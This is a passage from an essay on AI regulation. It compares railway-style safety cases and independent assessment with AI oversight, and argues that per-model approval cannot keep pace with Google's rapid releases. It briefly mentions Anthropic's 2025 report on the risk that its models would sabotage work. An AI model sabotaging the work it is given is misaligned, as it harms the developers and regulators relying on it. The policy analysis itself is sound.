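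Putting a number on confidence in the whole argument is harder still. Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, found it difficult to do this reliably. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is, generously, 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. A safe model can have a bad safety case, so this doesn't mean there is a 40 per cent chance of disaster. But 60 per cent confidence is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

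Developers have started to write such arguments about real models. Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 on the risk that its models would sabotage work, followed by broader risk reports in 2026. METR reviewed the later reports and found the kinds of flaw that an independent railway assessor looks for. Pachocki now wants developers to agree on how outsiders should challenge their safety cases before anyone first uses a more capable model. Railway law already requires an independent assessor for every significant change, so outside review there doesn't depend on the parties reaching an agreement.

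### Four models in seven weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a regulator that took three months to approve each model would receive about seven more from Google before it finished the first (13 weeks × 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 7.4). In the 44 months that the electricity industry's cold-weather standard took, Google would have released more than 100 models.

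Tools that do not require a decision on each model cope much better:

| Tool | Does it transfer to AI models? | At Google's pace | Competence the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes, with a duty to monitor | Unaffected | Understanding |
| Industry-drafted standards | Yes, for security and records | Too slow for new abilities | Understanding |
| Access rules for cloud computing | Yes, but for competition only | Unaffected | Mostly economics and law |
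| Independent safety assessment | The process does, but not the failure rates | Feasible if assessors can reuse earlier work | Understanding, with outside testers |
| Approval before release | Only with better tests of what an update changes | Months are too long | Repeating |
| Limits on ability | Only with a measure that covers all of training | Quick to check once the measure exists | Designing |
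| Cost-based prices for models | No | Out of date on arrival | Economics, which would not be enough |

Testing can keep pace with model releases. The UK AI Security Institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, while Google released a model about every 12 days. Legal decisions take much longer, as Ofcom's investigation of X shows, so even a regulator with excellent testers will fall behind if the law relies on a separate decision for each model.

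Railways save time by comparing a new system with one that is already safe. The EU's code of practice similarly lets a developer do less work on a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model might well qualify. This shortcut is of little use for a model that is clearly more capable than anything before it, such as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That model took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October, nine points above Google's previous model.

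Google had opened Carbon only to selected users at that point. A regulator could build on this kind of staged release by attaching conditions to each stage, such as an independent assessment before a model goes from selected users to the general public. Minor models could then pass through quickly, and the assessors could spend their time on the few that are much stronger than their predecessors. But a developer's own staff usually get a model before any customer does, so the first stage would have to be internal use.
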